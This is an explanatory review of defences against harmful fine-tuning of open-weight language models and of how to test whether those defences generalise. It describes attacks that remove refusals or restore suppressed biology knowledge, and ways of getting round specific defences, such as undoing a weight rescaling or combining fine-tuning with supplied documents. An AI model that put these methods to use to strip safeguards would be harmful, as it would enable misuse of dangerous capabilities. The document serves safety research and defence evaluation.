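SAM-unlearning, one of the six defences in the three-epoch study, was designed to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful answers in general and wrote new training code for it, so its failure may be due more to their changes than to the original method.

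Nearly all the evidence in both studies concerns refusals and may not apply to defences that suppress knowledge. If a defence had really removed the knowledge, 1,350 or 9,000 general examples of harmful requests and answers might contain too little of it for the model to relearn it.

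## Defences meant to hold against attacks not seen in training

To protect a model against attacks not seen in training, a developer can train it against much longer simulated attacks or attacks generated by a second network. The developer can also set the model up so that harmful training ruins it, make it slower to learn from any further training, or leave dangerous material out of its original training data. Filtering the data has produced the strongest results so far, but it is better at keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model than at protecting its refusals.

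### Longer simulated attacks

PATCHER, developed at Tsinghua University and three other institutions, trains a model against recorded full-parameter attacks that all use the same harmful dataset, optimiser and learning rate. Each attack lasts 300 steps, compared with 64 in TAR. The developers tested PATCHER well outside those settings, so their results show how far training against one kind of long attack generalises.

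*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* gives a theoretical reason for the extra length. During training, the defence follows an estimate of the gradient that would make the model safer after a real attack. If the simulated attack lasts T_train steps and the real one lasts T_test, the relative error of this estimate is at most about

η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)]

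when the learning rate η is small. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulated attack shrinks the second term. But the proof assumes that the attacker uses the same data and learning rate as the simulation, so it supports generalisation to longer attacks and to nothing else.

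The experiments fit this fairly well. The developers gave one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary safety training and applied PATCHER to another. They then attacked both with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, usually on harmful examples mixed into school mathematics. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model fully answered afterwards, averaged over three sets of requests.

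| Further difference from the simulated attacks | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Short warm-up | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| Different harmful dataset (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 55.6% | 34.6% |
| Different harmful dataset (Toxic-DPO) | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| Different optimiser (RMSProp) | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Twice the learning rate | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Five times the learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
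| LoRA at five times the learning rate | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Different training objective | 46.8% | 44.6% |

PATCHER withstood attacks more than six times as long as the simulated ones, and it still helped when the attack began with a warm-up. Its 30-point advantage fell to about 13 points when the learning rate doubled, to 6 or 7 under LoRA, and to 2 under a different training objective. In another version of the last attack, the defended model did slightly worse than the undefended one (42.1% compared with 40.7%). The LoRA test at the original learning rate is uninformative, because even the undefended model answered only 1.3% of the requests afterwards.

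The developers suggest adding simulated attacks with other learning rates, optimisers and objectives. That might well work, but it would again mean patching weaknesses one by one.

### Attacks invented by a second network

Whatever the optimiser or learning rate, a fine-tuning attack ends in some change to the weights. A defence could train against such changes directly, without simulating the steps that lead to them. In AntiDote, a second and much smaller network, called a hypernetwork, produces the changes. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2025), in *AntiDote*, describe the training as a contest between the two networks:

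1. The language model processes a harmful request, and the hypernetwork receives the model's internal activations as its input.
2. The hypernetwork outputs a set of LoRA matrices, and the program temporarily adds them to the model's weights.
3. The hypernetwork trains to make the altered model prefer a harmful answer to a safe one.
4. After several rounds, the program freezes the hypernetwork and trains the language model to prefer the safe answer even with the LoRA matrices in place.
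5. The program also removes the matrices and trains the unaltered model on ordinary tasks, to preserve its abilities.

The cycle then repeats, so the hypernetwork can adapt to the improved model. Its objective in step 3 is to maximise

log σ(log P(harmful answer) − log P(safe answer))

where P is the altered model's probability for each answer, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In step 4, the language model trains on the same formula with the two answers swapped.

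The hypernetwork's attacks have no learning rate, optimiser or number of steps. If the hypernetwork could produce every low-rank change that makes the model harmful, a defence that withstood them all would withstand any LoRA attack of the same rank, whatever training settings the attacker used. In practice, it produces only the changes it has learned. Full-parameter attacks can also make changes that no low-rank matrix can match.

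Sanyal and colleagues tested AntiDote on ten models with between 0.6 billion and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on data that was 20% harmful. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 38.6% of the time with ordinary safety training, 9.6% with Booster and 7.4% with AntiDote.

That is a large improvement on ordinary safety training but a small one on Booster, which gave essentially no protection when Hossain and colleagues attacked it with purely harmful data. AntiDote could fail in the same way. Its developers raised the share of harmful data no higher than 20%, and in a separate test on Qwen-2.5-7B, the unsafe answers rose from 4.5% when 5% of the data was harmful to 20.1% when 20% was. (The ten-model test gives 6.9% for the same model and the same share of harmful data, so the absolute scores are unreliable.)

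The developers also report results against 52 attacks, but at least 31 of these are jailbreak prompts, which don't change the model's weights and so don't test robustness to fine-tuning.

AntiDote lost most of its protection when it was trained with a hypernetwork that received a fixed summary of the request instead of the model's current activations. On Llama-3.2-3B, unsafe answers rose from 5.7% to 33.1%, about the same as the 33.7% for ordinary safety training. The hypernetwork could still generate a different attack for every request, but it could not respond to changes in the model. Generating attacks automatically may therefore achieve little unless the generator adapts as the defended model changes.

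Replacing the simulated steps with a hypernetwork also saves computing time. For a model with 12 billion parameters, Sanyal and colleagues report that training took 3.2 hours with AntiDote and 5.4 with TAR. A developer could use the saved time to train a larger hypernetwork or to cover a wider range of attacks, though nobody seems to have tested whether either would extend the protection to full-parameter fine-tuning on harmful data alone.

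### Disturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations instead of its weights. Stephen Casper and three co-authors proposed it in 2024 as a defence against failures that developers have not foreseen. At each training step, the method searches for a small change to the activations that pushes the model towards a harmful answer, then trains the model to answer safely despite that change.

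The method could help against fine-tuning because changes to the weights act through the activations. Suppose a layer multiplies its input a by the matrix W. An attack that changes W to W + ΔW shifts the layer's output by

δ = ΔW × a

For a given input, changing a layer's weights by ΔW has the same effect on the rest of the model as adding some shift δ to that layer's activations. A model that stays safe under every shift up to a certain size is therefore also safe against any change to that layer's weights that causes no larger shift, whether the attacker used LoRA or full-parameter fine-tuning, and at any learning rate. The simulated attacker has an advantage over a real one because it can choose a different δ for each request, while a real attacker has to use one ΔW for all of them.

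The size limit is the obvious weakness, because an attacker can keep training until the shifts exceed it, as in the first template that Zloczower and colleagues describe. The search for the worst δ is also approximate, and a real attack usually changes many layers at once.

Latent adversarial training has had small measured benefits against fine-tuning. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) for modest gains in resistance. They also added latent adversarial training to circuit breaking, which trains small LoRA matrices to scramble the model's activations on hazardous text while leaving those on harmless text alone. They disturbed six layers and used four search steps for each training step. The combination did about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, and somewhat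 better against certain prompt-only attacks.

The PATCHER paper also compared its defence with latent adversarial training on three kinds of jailbreak prompt. PATCHER had been trained only against changes to the weights, so all three kinds were new to it.

| Jailbreak method | Ordinary safety training | Latent adversarial training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.5% | 47.0% | 15.0% |
| ICA | 12.0% | 6.5% | 1.5% |
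| PAIR | 95.5% | 55.0% | 53.5% |

PATCHER did at least as well as latent adversarial training on all three, although it had barely generalised from one training objective to another. Robustness can evidently carry over to a very different threat and still fail against an attack similar to the one used in training, so a developer can't safely predict whether a defence will stop an attack by how similar it seems to those in training.

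### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM lets an attacker train the model but is meant to make the model useless in the process. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), which introduced the method, describes this as a dilemma for the attacker, who must give up either the attack or the model's abilities.

Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the model to reduce the cosine similarity between them,

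ρ = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ × ‖g_b‖)

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes one small step to lower the harmful loss, the ordinary loss changes by approximately

−η × ρ × ‖g_h‖ × ‖g_b‖

When ρ is negative, this change is positive, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers directly and trains the model on refusals. It relies on the refusal training to preserve ordinary abilities instead of using a separate term. Its developers found that this kept the model's internal representations of harmful prompts more stable.

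If ρ were exactly −1, the protection would be very general. A small weight change d alters the harmful loss by g_h · d and the ordinary loss by g_b · d. These two changes would have opposite signs for every d, so no optimiser, dataset or fine-tuning method could lower one loss without raising the other.

But the guarantee weakens quickly when the opposition is imperfect. If ρ is above −1, some direction lowers the harmful loss without affecting the ordinary loss at all. Along that direction, the harmful loss falls at

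√(1 − ρ²)

times its fastest possible rate. That is 44% when ρ is −0.9, and still 14% when ρ is −0.99. An attacker who trained the model to keep its ordinary abilities while learning to answer harmful requests would be slower but wouldn't face the dilemma. The formulas also describe only small steps from the released weights. After many steps, the gradients will have changed, and they may no longer oppose each other.

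*Self-Destructive Language Model* reports that SEAM was effective against a range of fine-tuning attacks, including several that took account of the defence. It leaves attacks that pursue a harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities to future research, but the calculation above suggests that these attacks would work. SEAM also needs a sample of ordinary tasks, and its developers used Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions. Harmful training might damage abilities similar to those in the sample but spare others that the attacker cares about.

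Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM. SDD failed in their tests, but this is only weak evidence about SEAM, because SDD ties harmful behaviour to ordinary ability through its training examples, while SEAM does so through opposing gradients.

The self-destructive design may make models less useful to ordinary users too. Kuo and colleagues found that SEAM and TAR generally made models worse at following harmless instructions. In 2026, both Kuo and colleagues and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reported that some defences against fine-tuning, including self-destructive ones, failed against methods that need no fine-tuning.

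### Slowing all gradient-based training

Convergence-rate control is an attempt to make fine-tuning slow whatever data the attacker uses. It relies on a basic fact about gradient descent. Near a minimum, a loss is shaped roughly like a bowl that may be much steeper in some directions than in others. Call the greatest curvature λ_max and the smallest λ_min. With the plain optimiser, training is stable only if

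η < 2 / λ_max

Each step removes a fraction η × λ_min of the remaining error in the flattest direction, so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to λ_max / λ_min. If a developer makes λ_max a hundred times larger without changing λ_min, an attack that used to take 500 steps takes about 50,000.

The developer can make fine-tuning slower without changing the model's outputs. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by u and then by v, both equal to 1. Changing u to 10 and v to 0.1 leaves the product the same. But a small change to v now has ten times as much effect on the output, and for a squared-error loss, the curvature with respect to v is a hundred times greater. Any learning rate low enough to keep v stable will train most other weights very slowly. Spectral deformation does the same to whole weight matrices by changing their singular values, which are the factors by which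 a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

The calculation doesn't involve harmful data, so the slowdown would apply both to attacks that remove refusals and to attacks that recover suppressed knowledge. It would also apply to harmless fine-tuning, so the defence would sacrifice what Rosati and colleagues call trainability.

The effect depends on the optimiser. Adam adjusts the step for each weight, which would cancel much of the effect in the example with u and v. Spreading the distortion over many weights would make it harder to cancel.

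The more serious limit is that the distorted model computes the same function as one that trains quickly. An attacker who works out the rescaling can divide u by 10, multiply v by 10, and then fine-tune a normal model. No proof about training speed can rule this out, because the rescaling is not training. The guarantee therefore covers only attackers who fine-tune the weights as the developer published them. Reversing the distortion in a large model could take expertise, but one expert could do it and share the result.

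### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

With any of the defences above, the model may still contain the knowledge or abilities an attacker wants. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, instead removed text about dangerous biology before training began. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

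The filter had two stages. The first checked each training document for technical terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents about hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in the data without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the rest and removed those it classified as being about the hazardous subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end GPUs.

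Training also ran in two phases, first on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text and then on 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% in the first phase and 9% in the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed about 5%. The classifier therefore kept almost half of the documents flagged in that phase, so a word list alone removes a lot of text that is probably harmless. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

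O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout. The researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over defences added after training, and they cite earlier work in which a few hundred steps or fewer undid such defences.

The 10,000 steps are also twenty times the 500 for which TAR's developers now claim resistance, though the comparison is rough because the models, data and scores all differ. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR because they considered it too expensive and difficult to run, and they pointed to retests in which it failed and the model lost general ability. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they used both alone and combined with latent adversarial training. They describe the combined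 version as similar to TAR, except that its simulated attacker changes activations instead of weights.

### Why the attack method matters less

Fine-tuning can draw on two sources of knowledge, the released weights and the attacker's data. When a defence suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, the attacker needs only one of the many training methods that can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them seem to have changed, and a little more training can revive the capabilities it hides. This would explain how fine-tuning on harmless data could restore abilities that RepNoise and TAR had appeared to remove.

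If the knowledge was never in the weights, the attacker has to supply it in the fine-tuning data, whatever method they use. The defender then has to estimate how much relevant text an attacker can collect and how much training the model needs to learn it, rather than predict which of countless training methods might work. The method could still affect how quickly the model learns, but trying forty combinations of settings on unrelated data shouldn't help.

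Researchers can test whether filtering the training data kept hazardous knowledge out of a model by fine-tuning the model on harmless text. If it did, the model's score on hazardous questions should stay about the same, whereas the same training often raises the score of a model whose knowledge is only suppressed. If the filtered model's score also rises, either the filter missed something or the model can work out the answers from the data that remained.

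The argument has a few gaps. A filter based on a word list will miss documents that discuss the subject in unusual terms. A model that is strong in general biology may also need only a small amount of extra text to fill in the missing part. That text may be easy to get, because the filter targets material that was in public training data. The attack used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% as many as the original training, which is a serious effort for an individual but not for a well-funded group.

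### Knowledge and refusals

The same reasoning does not apply well to refusals. A model that refuses to write a threatening letter can still write letters and recognise threats, and it needs both abilities for ordinary work such as fiction or legal advice. Even if a developer filtered every threatening letter out of the training data, the model could probably still write one by combining abilities that the filter did not remove.

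Attackers also need far less data to stop a model from refusing. The PATCHER paper cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful requests with answers was enough to make a model comply. Ten examples can't teach a model to write, so they must have changed how it used an ability it already had.

Some harms depend on both specialist knowledge and general ability. Filtering might remove detailed knowledge of a particular weapon, but it could hardly remove the ability to write persuasive lies or insecure code without making the model worse for everyone. Filtering is especially hard to use against cyber attacks because finding a weakness in a program takes largely the same knowledge as fixing it.

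### Weaknesses of filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. The models lacked this knowledge, but their general reading ability was intact. Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, whatever its source, so the two defences complement each other.

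The combination still failed against a staged attack, in which the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information with the question. So did every other defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested. The combination probably failed because the fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the supplied text then made up for the missing knowledge. For a model connected to the internet, filtering may therefore offer much less protection than the figure of 10,000 steps suggests, although an attacker would still have to find the right documents.

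The models were also fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Guessing scores about 25%, so even perfect filtering could lower the score by only about 25 points. Larger models know more, and they may learn new material from fewer examples or fill gaps by reasoning. It is an open question whether a filtered model with hundreds of billions of parameters would withstand 10,000 steps of fine-tuning.

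Filtering is also hard to change after training. A developer who finds that the filter missed a subject, or who wants to filter out chemistry as well as biology, would have to filter the data again and repeat the training. For a large model, that could cost far more than adding an attack to the list TAR trains against. Filtering also does little for developers who build on a model that someone else trained on unfiltered data, because the knowledge is already in the weights.

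## How to test whether a defence generalises

Rerunning the attack a patch targets is enough to show that the patch works, but showing that a defence generalises requires held-out attacks, which were not used to develop it. One way to guarantee that developers have such attacks is to deliberately leave a whole attack family out of development.

### Leaving out one attack family

The test has five steps:

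1. Sort the known attacks into families, such as LoRA attacks or attacks with a long warm-up.
2. Remove every member of one family from the simulated attacks, then build and tune the defence with the rest.
3. Attack the finished model with all the families, including the missing one.
4. Compare the post-attack score on the missing family with the score on the others.
5. Start again with a different family left out, until each has had a turn.

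If the model resists the attack family left out of training about as well as it resists the others, its protection extends to that family. If its score on that family is close to an undefended model's, the defence has only patched the families it trained on.

Such a test most easily goes wrong during tuning. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a defence, and their scores on the held-out attack family, where lower is better, vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest score will typically be about 8 points below the mean, so a developer who releases that version and reports its score will overstate its robustness by about 8 points. The developer should therefore use a separate group of attacks to choose between versions, and run the held-out family only once, at the end.

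The number of families also limits what the test can show. A defence that fails against 39% of all attack families still has about a 5% chance of passing a test with six:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

Even this assumes that the six families are a random sample of those an attacker might use, but they are the ones researchers have already thought of.

### TAR's patching figures

Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR with and without the two-phase attack (R→F), which amounts to a small test of this kind with one attack family left out. The published two-phase scores are averages over the two such attacks among the 26, and the average scores for the other 24 can be calculated from these and the overall means.

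| | Two-phase attacks | Other 24 attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase attacks left out of training | 58.7% | 43.8% | 15 points |
| Two-phase attacks included | 29.7% | 35.7% | −6 points |

The first row has a gap of 15 points, so TAR protected the model less well against the attack family left out of its training than against the rest. The second row has no gap, but this doesn't show that TAR now generalises, because the two-phase attacks had been added to its training. The 29.7% therefore measures how well TAR resists an attack it was trained on. Testing whether the patched model generalises would require another attack family left out of its training.

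Some of the 15-point gap may exist because the two-phase attacks are stronger than the others, and that part would remain however the developers trained the model. Comparing the two rows helps because the attacks are the same in both. Including the two-phase attacks in training lowered the score on them by 29 points and the score on the others by 8, so about 21 points of the improvement were specific to the family that the developers added.

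Tamirisa and colleagues chose this family because it had broken earlier versions of TAR, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for a typical family. The other 24 attacks also represent the families in training poorly, since only two match a simulated attack in everything but length.

A complete test would retrain TAR once for each attack family, with that family left out. This would take a lot of compute, since one model requires 48,000 simulated steps. The published model can already serve as the version without LoRA, because TAR's training never simulated LoRA attacks. One more training run, with LoRA included, would show how much of TAR's weakness to LoRA comes from leaving it out of training.

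### How well some attacks predict others

Leaving out a family of attacks is informative only if that family differs from the rest. If the omitted attacks are just the simulated ones at double the learning rate, a defence can pass without generalising far. Researchers can check whether the families differ by testing whether the omitted and simulated attacks tend to succeed against the same models.

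In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) collected data that can be used to test whether a defence generalises. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved the model at eight points during training with each method, and added the public TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They then ran 11 attacks on every model and recorded how much each attack raised the score on WMDP's biology questions. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six changed the model's activations or weights. Three of those six were fine-tuning attacks: LoRA on harmless text, LoRA on biology papers, and full-parameter fine-tuning on biology papers.

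Principal component analysis reduces many scores to a few from which the originals can be roughly reconstructed. Here, three such scores accounted for 89% of the variation in results across the 11 attacks. Che and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. If so, blocking a shared mechanism could stop attacks that nobody has tried.

But the 89% may exaggerate how much the attacks have in common. Che and colleagues centred the data but don't mention rescaling it, so the attacks with the most variable results would have dominated the analysis. These may well have been the fine-tuning attacks, which were the most damaging. The 65 models are also much closer to eight independent cases, because most are snapshots of the same few training runs.

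Prompt attacks were strongly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97), but attacks on weights and activations were generally less so. LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning on biology papers were less correlated with each other than prompt attacks were with attacks on activations. A developer who has tested a defence only against full-parameter fine-tuning therefore knows fairly little about how it would hold up against LoRA, which justifies treating the two as separate families.

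Che and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether attacks on the weights could reveal a model's vulnerability to unseen prompt attacks. For each model, they compared the more successful of LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then repeated the comparison with a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which only co-authors affiliated with the institute could see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 models.

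Testing with a strong kind of attack can give a cautious estimate of the damage from a weaker kind, even one the testers have never seen. The paper compares this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. But this reasoning doesn't help much with an unseen fine-tuning attack, which may be as strong as the ones in the test. The nearest equivalent is to test with a larger attack budget than the developer expects attackers to have.

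They also tried to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work on each model from the results of a few other attacks. They fitted the prediction to some unlearning methods and tested it on a method they had left out. In the main version, they also left out one prompt attack at a time. With four attacks as predictors, including attacks on the weights or activations raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The best combinations usually mixed several types of attack. The mixture helped to predict the worst case, but it didn't consistently help to predict the average success of prompt attacks. A varied list of attacks is therefore most useful for finding the worst result, which is the one that matters for released weights.

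Prediction was less successful across tasks. For most attacks, the damage done on WMDP was only weakly related to the models' results on the institute's own biology questions. All the models also came from one base model. A parallel experiment on refusals had only nine models, too few to show whether the correlations hold there.

### Failed attacks and broken models

A single run can make an attack look weaker than it is, as the retests with shuffled data showed. Tamirisa and colleagues now run each attack three times, but an attack that works one time in five will fail all three times about half the time:

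0.8³ ≈ 51%

If an attack works one time in ten, testers need 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it succeed. They should also report the worst run alongside the average. They should train the defence more than once too, since a different seed may produce a model that is easier or harder to attack.

A limit on lost ability, like the one that Hossain and colleagues use, rules out attacks that ruin the model, but a tester also has to check whether the defence itself ruined it. Che and colleagues set that damage against the fall in hazardous knowledge in what they call the unlearning score:

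(fall in WMDP score − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP score − 0.25)

A perfect result is 1, which means that the model can only guess at the hazardous questions and has lost nothing else. In their tests, the best TAR model lowered the WMDP score from 0.70 to 0.28, a fall of 0.42. The measure of general ability, half of which comes from a test of written answers, fell by 0.38. TAR's unlearning score was therefore

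(0.42 − 0.38) / (0.70 − 0.25) ≈ 0.09

This model was by far the most resistant in the comparison. No attack raised its WMDP score above 0.36, while the best models from the other seven methods reached between 0.57 and 0.71. But its fluency was poor, so Che and colleagues call its robustness "unremarkable". Fine-tuning removed more than 30 points of protection from every method that preserved general ability. For six of the eight methods, a single training step restored over 25 points.

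Testers should also check trainability, since a model that resists all fine-tuning, harmless or not, would pass every test that leaves out a family of attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues did this by training the biology version of TAR on economics. Its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the hazardous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. That is a good result, although they used a learning rate ten times lower than the lowest in the simulated biology attacks. They also acknowledge that if a well-meaning user's data contains some of the hazardous subject matter, the fine-tuned model may perform poorly at everything.

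### Harm at each attack budget

A score from the end of an attack doesn't show when the defence failed. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out that a model which stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both finish at the same score. Their toolkit runs a 500-step attack and measures the model every 100 steps. It then combines the measurements into one number, the tamper resistance integral, which is the average over the attack of

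(error rate on WMDP's biology questions) × (accuracy on general questions)

The repeated measurements are valuable, but the single number is hard to interpret. Of the 11 models tested, the top two had no added defence, and one of these was Qwen3 1.7B, a small model that may know little about hazardous biology. Multiplying by accuracy throughout the attack also penalises a defence for leaving the attacker with a broken model. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that keeping the model useful after an attack is the attacker's problem, which seems right for a malicious attacker. The developer mainly cares how useful the model is on release.

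TAR came last. Its average error rate on the biology questions was 91.7%, higher than the 75% expected from guessing among four options. Its average accuracy on general questions, 14.4%, was also worse than guessing would normally achieve. The model probably often gave no valid answer, so neither figure is a good measure of its knowledge, and the high error rate on biology is not good evidence of safety.

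A graph of harm against attack budget would avoid most of these problems. For each budget, the tester would plot the highest harm score that any attack achieved without ruining the model. A developer could then see what budget an attacker needs to reach a given level of harm, and could draw a separate line for the attack family left out of training. If that line rises at much smaller budgets than the others, the defence hasn't generalised. The tester needs to run separate attacks for each budget, with learning-rate schedules to match. The tests also need enough questions. Dahlgren and Muhamed use 100 from each benchmark, and with so few, a model that is only guessing will usually score between 17% and 33%.

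Attack budgets must be stated in comparable units. Casper and colleagues note that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best resistance that outside testers have found is only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat this comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look enormous. However, one step may use many examples. An attack with 10,000 examples takes about 156 steps at 64 examples per step, as in most of TAR's tests, and 1,250 steps at 8 per step, as in TamperTest. It may therefore be longer or shorter than an attack of several hundred steps, depending on the batch size.

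Retests of RepNoise and TAR found several weaknesses, which is good evidence that outsiders find problems the developers missed. The size of the difference between developers' and outsiders' results is unknown, and some of it may have causes other than poor generalisation, such as faults in the original tests. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computation and effort as competing measures of an attack, and say that no standard exists. Computation is probably the best single measure because it accounts for batch size and model size, though it leaves out the work of collecting data.

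### Who chooses the attacks

Developers know which attacks their defence handles well, and this can influence their choice of test even when they mean to be fair. It is more reliable for the developer to finish the model first and for another team to design adaptive attacks on it afterwards. Che and colleagues' study is a good example, since most of the defence developers could not have prepared for an attack they had no access to.

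Testers who keep an attack private can use it again on the next defence, but other researchers can't check whether it was any good. If the testers publish it, developers can train later models against it. An independent team would probably need both private and published attacks, with new attacks replacing the published ones.

No team can test everything. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which combinations of settings a test must include and which are redundant. They also mention ways of altering a model that researchers have not seriously tried against these defences, such as merging it with another model or storing its weights at lower precision. A defence could pass a strict test that leaves out each family of fine-tuning attacks in turn and still fail against one of these methods.

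### Measuring what an attacked model can do

OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss did not address whether defences generalise, because Wallace and colleagues assumed from the start that attackers would remove the model's refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model they know of whose developer has reported fine-tuning attacks carried out before release.

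Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain kinds of answer, to make gpt-oss comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained it for biology, with a web browser and a collection of specialist questions, and separately for cybersecurity, using easier hacking challenges and keeping the professional-level ones for the final test.

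In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but lower on the other three internal tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally stronger than the other open models of the time, but mostly by small margins. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other open models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download.

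The study also provides some evidence about data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's original training, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all of the relevant data, which is a much stronger measure, so the two results are compatible.

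A study of capability needs to cover far fewer attacks than a test of a safeguard. It needs only one attack that is close to the best available, whereas a safeguard has to withstand every attack within an attacker's means. OpenAI was well placed to run such an attack because it had its own training methods and data that a novice could not easily assemble. The result is still a lower bound on the model's capability, because another team might get more out of the same weights. Wallace and colleagues tried some alternatives, such as having several copies of the model vote on each biology answer, and found that this didn't help.

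The estimate may also go out of date. The released weights stay the same, but training methods, tools and public data improve, so an attacker several years later may get more from gpt-oss than OpenAI could in 2025. A developer can allow for this by requiring a wide margin between the attacked model's capabilities and the danger threshold. It can also repeat the study as methods improve, so that it can at least warn others if the risk has grown.
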